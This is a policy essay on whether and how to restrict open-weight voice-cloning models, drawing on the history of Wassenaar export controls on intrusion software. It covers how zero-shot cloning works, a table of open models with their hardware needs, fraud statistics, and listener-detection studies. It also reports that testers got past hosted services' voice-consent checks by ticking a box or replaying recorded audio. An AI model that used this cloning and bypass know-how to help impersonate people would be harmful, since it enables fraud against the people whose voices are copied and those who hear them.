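# Restricting open voice-cloning models: lessons from the export controls on hacking tools

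## What hacking tools, voice-cloning models and export controls are

A voice-cloning model is an AI model that produces new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. Companies and research groups have published many of these as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run the model without the developer's involvement. People use them to narrate audiobooks, dub films and give patients who have lost their speech a voice like their old one. Fraudsters use them to impersonate relatives and executives. A government that wants to restrict the release of these models has to write a rule for software that both legitimate users and fraudsters use.

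States have already used export controls to restrict hacking tools, which are tools for breaking into computers. An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or to share them with foreigners. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that then had 41 member states and agrees on which items to control, added hacking tools to its list. The wording also covered tools that security researchers use to protect computers, and governments, companies and researchers fought over it and revised it for most of the following decade.

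### Exploits, and who uses them

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider make the program do what its owner did not intend. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and the code or input that uses it an exploit. The classic example is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside memory for a name of up to a hundred characters but never checks the name's length. If an attacker sends three hundred characters, the extra ones overwrite the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of the next instruction it should run. The attacker chooses those characters so that the address leads to the attacker's own instructions. Modern systems have defences against this, so a working exploit today often combines several flaws.

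A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. An exploit for one is valuable because no update protects the victim, and it loses most of its value once the maker releases a fix and people install it. Companies that sell commercial spyware, mostly to governments, combine exploits with a program that stays on the victim's phone, copies messages and receives commands from the customer's server.

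Defenders need exploits too. In a penetration test, an organization such as a bank hires a firm to attack it and signs an agreement on which systems the testers may touch and when. The testers scan the systems for flaws, run exploits against them, see how far into the network they can get, and report what they found so that the bank can fix it. A criminal would do much the same up to the report, often with the same software. Metasploit, a free public collection of ready-made exploits, has long been popular with both testers and criminals. Researchers who find a new flaw also tend to write a small exploit as a proof of concept, because a software maker can't easily dismiss a report that includes a working demonstration.

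In 2015, security professionals told the US government that they build proofs of concept with the same tools that a hacker uses to design an attack, as *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, by the lawyer David Hall (2016), recounts. The difference between a tester and an attacker is the owner's permission, which nobody can find by inspecting the code. This matters for export controls because they mostly work by describing an item's technical features.

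### From a list entry to a licence

An export control system centres on a control list, a published catalogue of items that need a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Software for creating or controlling intrusion tools is listed under the code 4D004, where the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. Neighbouring entries cover equipment (4A005) and technology (part of 4E001), which here means know-how such as designs, instructions and technical help.

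Suppose an American firm wants to sell penetration-testing software to a bank abroad. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The firm compares its software with the entries on the list. Nobody does this for it, although it can ask BIS for a formal ruling. If no entry fits, the software can usually go without a licence, subject to separate bans on certain countries, buyers and uses.
2. If an entry fits, the firm looks up the reasons for control attached to it, such as national security, and checks them against a chart of countries. The same item may need a licence for one destination and none for another.
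3. The firm checks for a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying if stated conditions are met.
4. If no exception applies, the firm files an application that names the item, the buyer, the end user and the intended use.
5. BIS shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the executive order that governs the process, the agencies have 90 days to settle the case or send it up to the President.
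6. BIS approves the export, approves it with conditions (a ban on resale, for example), returns the application or refuses it.

Complying with export controls is routine for a large arms manufacturer, but for a lone researcher even the first step, working out whether an entry on the control list covers their work, can be a serious obstacle, since misreading an entry can lead to a fine or a criminal case. The European Union works on the same principle, with one common list and national authorities that decide on licences.

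The word "export" also covers more than a newcomer would expect. Emailing controlled source code to a colleague in another country is an export. Under US law, so is showing it to a foreign national in a California office, which is known as a deemed export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. A large exemption covers software and information already open to the public, and much of the argument over open-weight models depends on it.

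BIS can also write to a single company and require a licence where the list alone would not, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling some of its AI chips to China. The June 2026 order likewise went to one company and named two models. This approach is fast and spares the government from having to define a category, but it gives other developers little idea of what would lead to a similar order against them.

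### What the Wassenaar Arrangement can and cannot do

Most of the dual-use entries on national export-control lists come from international groups. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed the entry on hacking tools. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) dates the arrangement to 1996, when it replaced a stricter Cold War body that had closed two years earlier. Wassenaar's members meet once a year in Vienna and agree two lists by consensus, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies. They also tell one another about transfers of listed items and about some of the licences they have refused.

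The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors and no means of enforcement. By contrast, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons can send inspectors to a member state at short notice, and the member cannot refuse. An entry on Wassenaar's control list has no legal force until a member writes it into national law, and each member chooses how, so two members can apply the same entry quite differently. For example, the EU had its version of the hacking-tool entry in force by the end of 2014, while the United States was still without one in 2021.

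Controls are hard to add or remove because the members decide by consensus. When the US government decided in 2016 that part of the 2013 entry was a mistake, it needed all 41 members to agree to the correction, and Hall notes that the Commerce Secretary could not predict whether they would. The problem has become worse since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has used its membership to impede updates, which pushed other states to adopt their own controls outside the arrangement. The members have no formal way to expel Russia.

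India became the 42nd member of the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, but China and Israel remain outside it. Israel is home to some of the best-known spyware companies. China's absence matters more for voice cloning, because Chinese developers publish several of the strongest open-weight models.

### How a voice-cloning model works

Older voice-cloning systems needed long recordings of a speaker and new training for each voice. Developers train current models once, on speech from a very large number of people, and a user can then clone a new voice by supplying a few seconds of it. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning.

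The first step is to turn the reference recording into numbers that capture how the speaker sounds. The sample code for Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, a small open-weight model, takes a clip of five to ten seconds and computes a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. Fish Audio's S2 Pro instead encodes the whole clip with a codec, a program that compresses sound into a sequence of codes, and the model receives those codes before the text, according to SGLang's *FishAudio S2 Pro* guide. The model then continues in the same voice, much as a language model continues a paragraph in the style of its opening.

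Next the model generates speech for the new text as more codes. In S2 Pro, a larger network works forward through time and predicts one code at each time step, which carries roughly the content of the speech. A smaller network then adds nine more codes for the finer acoustic detail. Finally, the codec turns the codes back into a sound wave. Because the user writes the text, they can make the cloned voice say any sentence.

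Cloning a voice takes little skill. Zyphra's sample code is ten lines of Python, and some models can be used through a web page instead. The programmer Simon Willison recorded himself reading from his own website, pasted in a different text, and got back audio of it in his own voice. He concluded that anyone with a graphics card and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser, can now clone a voice.

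Some models that read text aloud cannot clone voices, a distinction that will matter for definitions. Kokoro, one of the most widely downloaded open speech models, has 54 preset voices and no way to add another. NVIDIA removed cloning from its open Magpie-Multilingual model before publishing it.

### Which models anyone can download

The most useful public ranking is Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, where people listen to two clips of the same text, without knowing which models made them, and vote for the more natural one. The votes are converted into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In June 2026 the list held 84 models, 15 of them with open weights, and the best of those 15 was Fish Audio's S2 Pro. By late August, according to Pinggy's *Best Open Source Self-Hosted Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* (2026), a new model, BreezeBlue's Breeze TTS 2, had overtaken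 it with a score of 1,215. The flagship model that the voice company ElevenLabs sells as a service scored 1,177.

That ranking lets each developer use its own stock voices, however, which favors Breeze. A second board is more informative about impersonation because every model on it has to clone the same eight voices. On that board, Pinggy found three open-weight models nearly tied: Mistral's Voxtral TTS scored 1,010, Breeze 1,002 and S2 Pro 1,000. The best closed model, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, scored 1,120. On the usual Elo scale, a 110-point gap means that listeners prefer the leader about 65% of the time. The closed models are still better, but open ones win about a third of the comparisons, and a phone fraudster doesn't need the voice that listeners prefer.

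The table lists the main open-weight voice-cloning models as of late 2026. Where the developer's file size is missing, the number of parameters gives a rough estimate, since a billion parameters usually take up about two gigabytes.

| Model (developer) | Recording needed | Size | Hardware | Licence on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral) | About 3 seconds | About 4 billion parameters | One graphics card with 16 GB | Non-commercial |
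| Breeze TTS 2 (BreezeBlue) | A reference clip | 3 billion parameters | Graphics card with 12 GB | Non-commercial |
| S2 Pro (Fish Audio) | A clip and its transcript | 4 billion parameters | About 48 GB in one tested set-up | Non-commercial |
| Drama 3 (Fish Audio) | A reference clip | 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active at a time | 37 GB of graphics memory | Free for firms with revenue under $500,000 a year |
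| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B (Alibaba) | 3 seconds | 4.54 GB | A few GB of graphics memory | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-TTS 0.6B (Alibaba) | 3 seconds | 2.52 GB | Ordinary processor, in a 1.9 GB community version | Apache 2.0 |
| VoxCPM2 (OpenBMB) | A reference clip | 2 billion parameters | About 8 GB, or an ordinary processor | Apache 2.0 |
| ZONOS3-Mini (Zyphra) | 5 to 10 seconds | 0.9 billion parameters | Graphics card in the sample code | Apache 2.0 |
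| Chatterbox (Resemble AI) | About 5 seconds | 0.5 billion parameters | No official figure | MIT |

The figures for ZONOS3-Mini come from Zyphra's own page, and the parameter counts for the two Fish Audio models come from Fish Audio. OpenBMB's *VoxCPM2* page gives that model's size. Willison took the Qwen file sizes from the download site Hugging Face, and VoiceRadar's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3-TTS with voice cloning from three seconds of audio* gives the length of recording. Fish Audio publishes no minimum hardware requirement for S2 Pro, and the figure here comes from vLLM's *fishaudio/s2-pro* recipe, which used a data-centre card. Bartlett (2026) collected the details of Drama 3 and the small Qwen version from the model pages for *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*. The remaining figures come from the blog of Pinggy, a software vendor, and should be checked before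 anyone uses them in a legal text.

Apart from the Fish Audio models, every model in the table runs on hardware that a keen gamer might own, and the smallest run on a laptop. The licences differ more than the word "open" suggests. Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone copy, change, sell and pass on the weights. The non-commercial licences forbid business use, which restricts a company with a legal department but does very little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the file.

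### Downloaded weights and hosted services

A hosted service runs a model on its provider's computers. The customer sends text and a recording over the internet and gets audio back, so the provider can see requests, refuse them, keep records and close accounts. With downloaded weights, the model runs on the user's machine and the developer sees nothing. A developer can use both approaches. Mistral published the weights of Voxtral TTS in March 2026, but Bartlett reports that its successor, released that October, is available only through Mistral's servers, at $13 per million characters.

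Two episodes show how much the difference matters when someone wants to withdraw a model. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both hosted models. It had taken them offline by that night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everybody. The company objected that the government had not specified its security concerns. The government could also loosen the restriction in stages. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that the ban had been partially lifted by 27 June and that the administration controlled which companies got access. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,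 reported the end of the controls on 30 June. The letter that ended them also removed the licence requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes it.

The other episode involves VibeVoice, a Microsoft speech model that could produce 90 minutes of audio with four distinct speakers. Microsoft published it on 26 August 2025 and withdrew the weights ten days later because people had used the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then others had copies, which the MIT licence allowed them to share with anyone. Pinggy found copies still online a year later, although Microsoft had acted quickly and voluntarily, without having to persuade a government or wait for an appeal.

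### Dates

- **December 2013:** The Wassenaar states add tools for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software to their dual-use list.
- **December 2014:** The EU's version of the entry takes effect.
- **20 May 2015:** BIS proposes a US rule and invites comments, nearly all of which are hostile.
- **1 March 2016:** Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announces that the United States has asked the other members to drop the controls on technology for developing intrusion software.
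- **December 2017:** The Wassenaar states narrow the entry and exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyber incidents.
- **October 2021:** BIS publishes a new US rule with a licence exception for cybersecurity exports. It takes effect in March 2022, and BIS issues a final version that May.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, leaving open-weight models out. In May, days before companies must comply, the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule.
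- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifts the order on 30 June.

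## Name the harm and the people who cause it

Drafters of a restriction on voice-cloning models should first write down which harm it should reduce and who causes that harm. The answer determines much of the rest, including which products the definition must cover, who can safely have an exemption, and what would count as evidence that the rule works. The Wassenaar states had a fairly clear answer in 2013, but less than a year and a half later the US government proposed a rule based on a different one.

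### What the 2013 entries were for

Protesters overthrew several Arab governments in 2011, and the archives those governments left behind showed that Western companies had supplied them with censorship and surveillance technology. Anderson (2015) recounted this in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, a joint submission with Human Rights Watch and four other organisations. Two products became the standard examples. The French company Amesys had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya an internet-monitoring system called Eagle. FinFisher, spyware that infects individual computers, turned up in several countries with poor human-rights records. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) repeats an allegation that FinFisher's users targeted some 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human-rights lawyers, activists and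 politicians.

Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, along with Reporters Without Borders, Privacy International and others, documented more of the trade. French judges opened an inquiry into Amesys in 2012 after two rights groups filed complaints, and Cisco faced a lawsuit in the United States over equipment it had sold to China. Anderson and the other signatories doubted that such cases would bring victims much redress, especially in American courts. Export licensing had the advantage of requiring an official to look at the buyer before the sale. The Wassenaar states had also set a recent precedent by agreeing to control equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic by posing as a cell tower.

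France backed a 2013 entry on internet monitoring centres after the Amesys revelations, and the United Kingdom led the work on the entry for intrusion software. The French-backed entry caused little trouble. It described a large and unusual kind of system. According to Privacy International, BIS expected it to cover only five or six products. The British-led entry had to describe spyware like FinFisher by its technical functions, and many ordinary security tools have similar functions.

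Both entries dealt with a small number of companies that had offices, sales staff and contracts with governments, so an official could ask who the customer was and expect an answer. Someone who causes harm with voice cloning may never have bought the software.

### How a change of purpose widened the target

The US proposal of May 2015 would have controlled exports to every country except Canada for reasons of national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism. Officials would still have considered human rights when they assessed a licence application, but human rights did not determine which exports needed a licence.

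If the worry is a government that spies on its critics, the danger lies in selling that government a working system, since the same software does no harm in the hands of a bank's security team. For national security, the danger is the capability itself, so a better exploit is a stronger reason for control whoever holds it. BIS's wording fitted the national-security purpose. BIS named penetration-testing products and unpublished vulnerability research, and it set a presumption of refusal for anything with zero-day capabilities, although a team testing a bank in Oslo could need such a product as much as a secret police force does.

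Anderson and the rights groups asked BIS for a rule closer to the original purpose. They wanted the control on technology for developing intrusion software to apply only to transfers made to governments or for military or law-enforcement purposes. They also wanted broad permission to sell testing tools to non-governmental users.

The change of purpose does not explain all of the overreach. The 2013 text was already broad, and because Wassenaar is a security body, US regulators routinely attach a national-security label to the items it lists. BIS officials also told Privacy International that they had never intended to control exploits. But the British officials behind the international text, who had been applying it since the start of 2015, read it as not covering vulnerability research or zero-days. Knowing the rule's purpose seems to have helped them read it narrowly.

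A voice-cloning rule could drift in the same way. The non-profit product-testing group Consumer Reports wrote mainly about scams in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, its announcement of a petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The group's policy analyst Grace Gedye added that voice cloning can threaten national security, and cited the impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Both concerns are reasonable, but they call for different rules. A rule against phone fraud has to make it harder for a petty criminal to imitate a private person cheaply. A foreign intelligence service could train its own model, so a ban on publishing weights would hardly slow it down.

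### What people do with cloned voices

The best-known fraud is the distress call, in which a caller who sounds like a grandchild describes a car accident or an arrest and asks for money at once. Fraudsters also imitate executives to request wire transfers, and they use AI-generated voices of celebrities to promote fake investment clubs. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes all of these frauds. The FBI also warned the public in May and December 2025 about messages from people posing as senior US officials.

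The clearest case of a false recording is the robocall of January 2024, in which a cloned voice of President Biden told Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) puts the number of recipients in the tens of thousands. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call, and Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the audio for $150. Regulators later fined Kramer $6 million.

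The people behind these harms have little in common. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to run the scams. Two Americans were behind the robocall, and an American phone company carried it to American voters. An export control would not have affected it even if Carpenter had used a downloaded model.

### What the loss figures leave out

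In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the losses reported to it that year ($20.9 billion). The table compares the five largest kinds of online fraud.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million |
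| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million |
| All complaints, including other types | $20,877 million | $893 million |

All of these figures cover more than voice cloning. The FBI applies the AI label whenever a complaint refers to artificial intelligence, so it includes chatbot-written messages, fake videos and presumably fake "AI trading" platforms as well as cloned voices. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and much of that involves written conversations. The FBI reports over $5 million in losses from distress scams, less than 1% of the AI-related total, but it is unclear whether this covers only calls with a cloned voice or all such calls.

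The true amount could be far higher. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not mention AI because they don't know that the voice was synthetic. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams also don't realise how far AI was involved.

The FTC's totals are larger but even less useful for this purpose. The FTC (2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the figure for 2020. About $920 million of that went to people posing as government officials. These scams reached victims by text, phone, email, social media and search results, and the agency does not identify which ones used AI. In a consumer notice, the FTC (2026) also reported a 40% rise in complaints about government imposters, which it attributed partly to messages about unpaid road tolls. Those scams typically arrive as texts, so part of the rise probably has nothing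 to do with voice cloning. The FBI's $798 million for government impersonation also can't be added to the FTC's $920 million, because the same loss may appear in both.

### Whether listeners can tell

A cloned voice is useful to a fraudster only if the listener accepts it, and several research groups have tested this.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the largest of these experiments, with 1,290 listeners and 124,876 judgements. Each listener heard a recording of a public figure, then a second clip, and answered whether both came from the same speaker. When the second clip was a clone of that public figure, made with Cartesia's Sonic 3, listeners said the speakers were different in 41% of responses. They also said this in 31% of responses when both clips were genuine recordings of the same person from different occasions, so the clones did only ten percentage points worse than real recordings.

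Barrington and colleagues used a service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 ordinary people, rather than celebrities, and asked 304 listeners to compare pairs of clips. The median listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one speaker and 11% for two similar-sounding strangers. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, while guessing would be right half the time.

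The acceptance rates for clones were 59% and 83%. One likely reason for the gap is that the speakers in the ElevenLabs experiment all recorded themselves for one project through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took clips from separate interviews and podcasts. In both experiments, though, listeners accepted clones roughly 85% as often as real recordings. This comparison is loose because one study reports averages and the other medians.

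Two smaller experiments tested whether synthetic voices sound human. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues had 50 listeners judge 40 human voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. They found that clones can sound as real as human voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues came closest to an actual scam. They wrote scripts for bank, tax, lottery and prize fraud and had human speakers and synthetic voices deliver them in calm and urgent tones. On average, the 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. The sample was very small, and the synthetic voices were stock commercial ones, so the experiment didn't test whether a parent would mistake a clone for their own child. The literature reviewed in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026)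 also suggests that unaided listening is unreliable.

No experiment here reproduces the most important case, a phone call in which a frightened parent hears what sounds like their own child. Familiarity should help the parent detect a clone, since people recognise familiar voices much more accurately than they match unfamiliar ones, and 78% of the judgements in VIPBench came from listeners who did not identify the speaker. But panic and poor phone audio should make the parent easier to fool.

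Nearly all the clones also came from hosted commercial services. Tang and Groh added a test with CosyVoice 2, an open-weight model, but 60 pairs of clips are too few for a firm comparison. The closest evidence on open models is still the listener ranking described earlier, in which open models won about a third of comparisons with the best closed model.

It is also unclear how much a convincing clone adds to a scam that already worked without one. The FBI has an established category for the "grandparent" scheme, which needs only a caller who cries and talks fast. Earlier research that Bhatti and colleagues summarise found that people often go along with scam calls even after voicing suspicion.

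### How much of the harm depends on open models

Neither the FBI nor the FTC publishes figures on which software fraudsters use, so there is no official estimate of how much harm came from downloaded models. In the robocall case, Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a hosted service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month.

Hosted services could in principle stop such uses, because they can check whose voice a customer uploads. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested how well Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify did so. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee (IT Brew, 2025). ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the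 right to clone the voice.

Descript and Resemble AI did more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got past this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript made the user record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami called this somewhat effective, but IT Brew reported that Consumer Reports thought it was easy to bypass.

Biometric Update published one company's reply, which listed the safeguards it already used, including a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. That system might have stopped the Biden robocall, but it wouldn't protect a grandmother from a scammer who clones her grandson's voice from videos he posts online.

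The test is now well over a year old, and the companies may have changed their products since. The only notable later test covered just Speechify. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group working with law students at UCLA, filed a complaint about the company with the FTC and state attorneys general. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), testers opened free and paid accounts and tried scripts from known scams. They reported that the consent checks were easy to evade and that they found no effective filter on what a cloned voice could say. The complaint is one side's case against a company, but it matches what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

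If a fraudster can clone a voice on a hosted service by ticking a box, there is little reason to install a model at home, which suggests that open models cause a small share of the harm. But a hosted provider may hold payment details and a record of every request, so a careful criminal has a reason to prefer software that nobody else can monitor. That incentive would grow if hosted services tightened their checks. Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn of The Register that open-source software complicates matters, but thought it still worthwhile to press American companies to do better.

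### A worked example of marginal risk

What a drafter needs to estimate is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A rule on open models can prevent at most that amount. One way to estimate its effect is to multiply four numbers:

The harm averted equals the number of cases multiplied by three shares: the share done with open models, the share of those users whom the rule keeps from getting a copy, and the share of the blocked users who do not switch to another tool.

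The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of cloned-voice fraud in a year, and fraudsters use open models in 400 (40%) of them. The rule keeps 30% of those users from getting a copy, which affects 120 cases. Half of the blocked users continue with another tool. The rule then prevents 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 60 cases, or 6% of the total.

The next table changes one share at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

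| Share that changes | Cases averted if it is 0.1 | Cases averted at its starting value | Cases averted if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done with open models (starts at 0.4) | 15 | 60 | 135 |
| Kept from a copy (starts at 0.3) | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Do not switch tools (starts at 0.5) | 12 | 60 | 108 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, changing any one of them by 10% changes the result by 10%, but some inputs can change more than others. In this example, the share kept from getting a copy has the most room to rise because it starts lowest. But for a model that is already public, even a share of 0.1 looks optimistic. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice after ten days, and copies were still online a year later. At a share of 0.01, the rule would avert two cases.

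A drafter could avoid that problem by restricting only future releases, since a developer can withhold a file it hasn't yet published. But blocked users can still use the models that are already out, or a hosted service that asks them to tick a box. Suppose the rule keeps 80% of users from the new model and only 5% of those users fail to find a substitute. The rule then averts 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 16 cases. Whether the rule covers old models or new ones, at least one of the shares is likely to be small.

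The inputs also affect each other. If hosted services verified consent properly, more fraudsters would start with open models, and fewer users blocked from open models could switch to a hosted service. With 60% of cases done with open models and 80% of blocked users unable to switch, the same rule averts 144 cases out of 1,000. So a restriction on open models would achieve little until hosted services verify consent properly.

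The case for restricting a future release would be strongest if the model could do something existing ones cannot, because users would then have no close substitute. Such a model might hold a live conversation in a cloned voice, cheaply enough to call thousands of people at once. Bhatti and colleagues describe an experimental system, ViKing, that already joins a language model to synthetic speech and a phone line and extracts sensitive information from the people it calls. To justify a restriction, a drafter would need to show that the new model makes such calls easier than today's downloads do, not just that its voice sounds somewhat more natural.

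## Define the tool to be restricted

Once drafters know which harm they want to reduce, they have to define the restricted software clearly enough that a developer can tell whether the rule covers a given program. The Wassenaar states defined hacking tools in only a few lines, based on what the software does inside a computer.

### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) quotes the definition of intrusion software from the 2018 list. The members had revised the entries around the definition in 2017 but kept the definition itself on the list. To count as intrusion software, a program must meet a condition about evading defences and perform at least one of two functions.

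The condition is that somebody must have "specially designed or modified" the program either to hide from what the list calls "monitoring tools" or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that detect intruders on a network. The notes give three examples of protective countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions that sit in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation shuffles the parts of a program in memory so that an attacker can't predict their addresses. Sandboxing confines a program to a sealed-off area. The buffer overflow described earlier requires an attacker to know an address and usually to make the computer run instructions that arrived as data, so on a modern system it fails unless it also defeats these defences. Most working exploits therefore meet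 the condition, unlike a word processor.

The two functions narrow the definition much less. The first is extracting data from a device or changing data on it, which almost any program does. The second is modifying "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it runs instructions from outside. The buffer overflow is the textbook case, but the list doesn't define "standard", and plenty of legitimate software changes how other programs run. Separating hacking tools from other software therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about defences.

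An ordinary firewall isn't intrusion software, however much data it reads, because it isn't designed to avoid detection or defeat defences. Ruohonen and Kimppa overlook this condition when they argue that the wording covers large parts of the security industry, on the grounds that a firewall extracts data from a network much as the definition describes. They make a better case that the definition is also too narrow. Many attacks never run any outside instructions. On a badly written website, for instance, an attacker may change the account number in a web address and see another customer's statement. A script that does this thousands of times extracts data, but it may not defeat any of the listed defences, in which case the definition leaves it out.

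The definition also excludes debuggers, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), reverse-engineering tools (which help people work out how a program functions from its finished code), and digital rights management software (which stops people from copying films and music). These exclusions suggest that the drafters knew the functions they had listed were too broad. Named exceptions help only the products that somebody thought of, or lobbied for, before the text was final.

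Unlike the others, the last exclusion depends partly on who installs the software. It covers software that manufacturers, administrators or users install "for the purposes of asset tracking or recovery", such as a hidden program that reports the location of a stolen laptop. The same program could fall within the definition if a stranger installed it. This is the only part of the 2013 text that comes close to making the owner's consent a condition.

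The French-backed entry on internet monitoring shows how drafters can avoid most of this trouble. Ruohonen and Kimppa list its conditions, all of which a product must meet. It must work on a "carrier class" network, meaning a national backbone. It must analyse the content of the traffic, and extract and index parts of it. It must also search by "hard selectors", such as a name, email address or phone number, and map the relationships of a person or group. A bank doesn't need a product on that scale to monitor its own network, so the entry needs no exemption for banks.

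### Controls on the tools around intrusion software

The Wassenaar list controls the things people use to make and run intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out BIS's proposal to copy this design into US law. Equipment (4A005) and software (4D004) would need a licence if specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. So would software for developing or producing the equipment. A new part of 4E001 would cover the know-how required for developing intrusion software.

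Controlling intrusion software itself would create practical problems. A traveller with an infected phone would be exporting a listed item each time they crossed a border, and an antivirus company would need a licence to send a captured virus to its laboratory abroad. BIS instead described its targets as "command and delivery platforms", which fits how spyware companies sell their products.

But the design makes the list sensitive to errors in the definition. If the definition is too broad, the list covers every tool built to work with the programs it wrongly includes, and then the software for building those tools. The entry on know-how has a stranger effect, because it controls instructions for writing programs that anyone may export freely once they are written.

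The table runs six kinds of software through the 2013 text, leaving aside the exemption for published material.

| Item | Is it intrusion software? | Does the list control it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware | The program on the phone is | Yes, through the rest of the product | The customer's server delivers the program and communicates with it |
| Penetration-testing framework | The exploits inside it are | Yes | It generates and delivers exploits |
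| Debugger | No | No | The definition excludes it by name |
| Automatic updater | No, in the ordinary case | No | Its makers don't design it to evade defences |
| Security agent that alters other programs | Unclear | Unclear | It depends on whether inserting code counts as defeating a countermeasure |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | Usually | Not the exploit, but the know-how behind it | 4E001 covers technology for developing it |

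The drafters had spyware in mind, and the text handles it well. The program that hides on the victim's phone is not controlled, but the console that builds a copy for each target and the server that receives the stolen messages are, and the vendor can't sell a usable system without them. A penetration-testing framework has the same parts. The definition doesn't distinguish it from spyware, and the BIS proposal covered both.

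A debugger performs the execution function more thoroughly than most malware, because it can pause another program, rewrite its memory and choose which instruction runs next. It would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because its makers rarely design it to evade security software, but the definition makes this certain by excluding debuggers by name. Updaters have no such exclusion. An updater fetches instructions from outside and changes an installed program, so it performs both functions and falls outside the definition only because of the condition about defences.

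The security agent is the hardest of the six. Companies install these agents on staff computers to spot attacks, and many agents insert their own code into every running program to watch what it does. This changes the program's execution path so that outside instructions can run. To watch a web browser, the agent may also have to reach inside the browser's sandbox, sometimes with the operating system's help and sometimes by a trick. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether this "defeats" the sandbox. If it does, the agent is intrusion software, and the console a company uses to manage the agent on 10,000 laptops needs an export licence.

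A proof of concept typically makes the vulnerable program open something harmless, such as the Windows calculator, to show that an attacker could make it open something else. Opening the calculator is not on the program's normal path, so the exploit usually counts as intrusion software, which can be exported without a licence. BIS confirmed in published answers that sending a proof of concept abroad would not require a licence. Nor would sharing information about a flaw and its causes, but sharing information on making an exploit that can "reliably and predictably" defeat countermeasures would. So a researcher could email an exploit to a foreign software company but might need a licence to explain how it gets past the defences.

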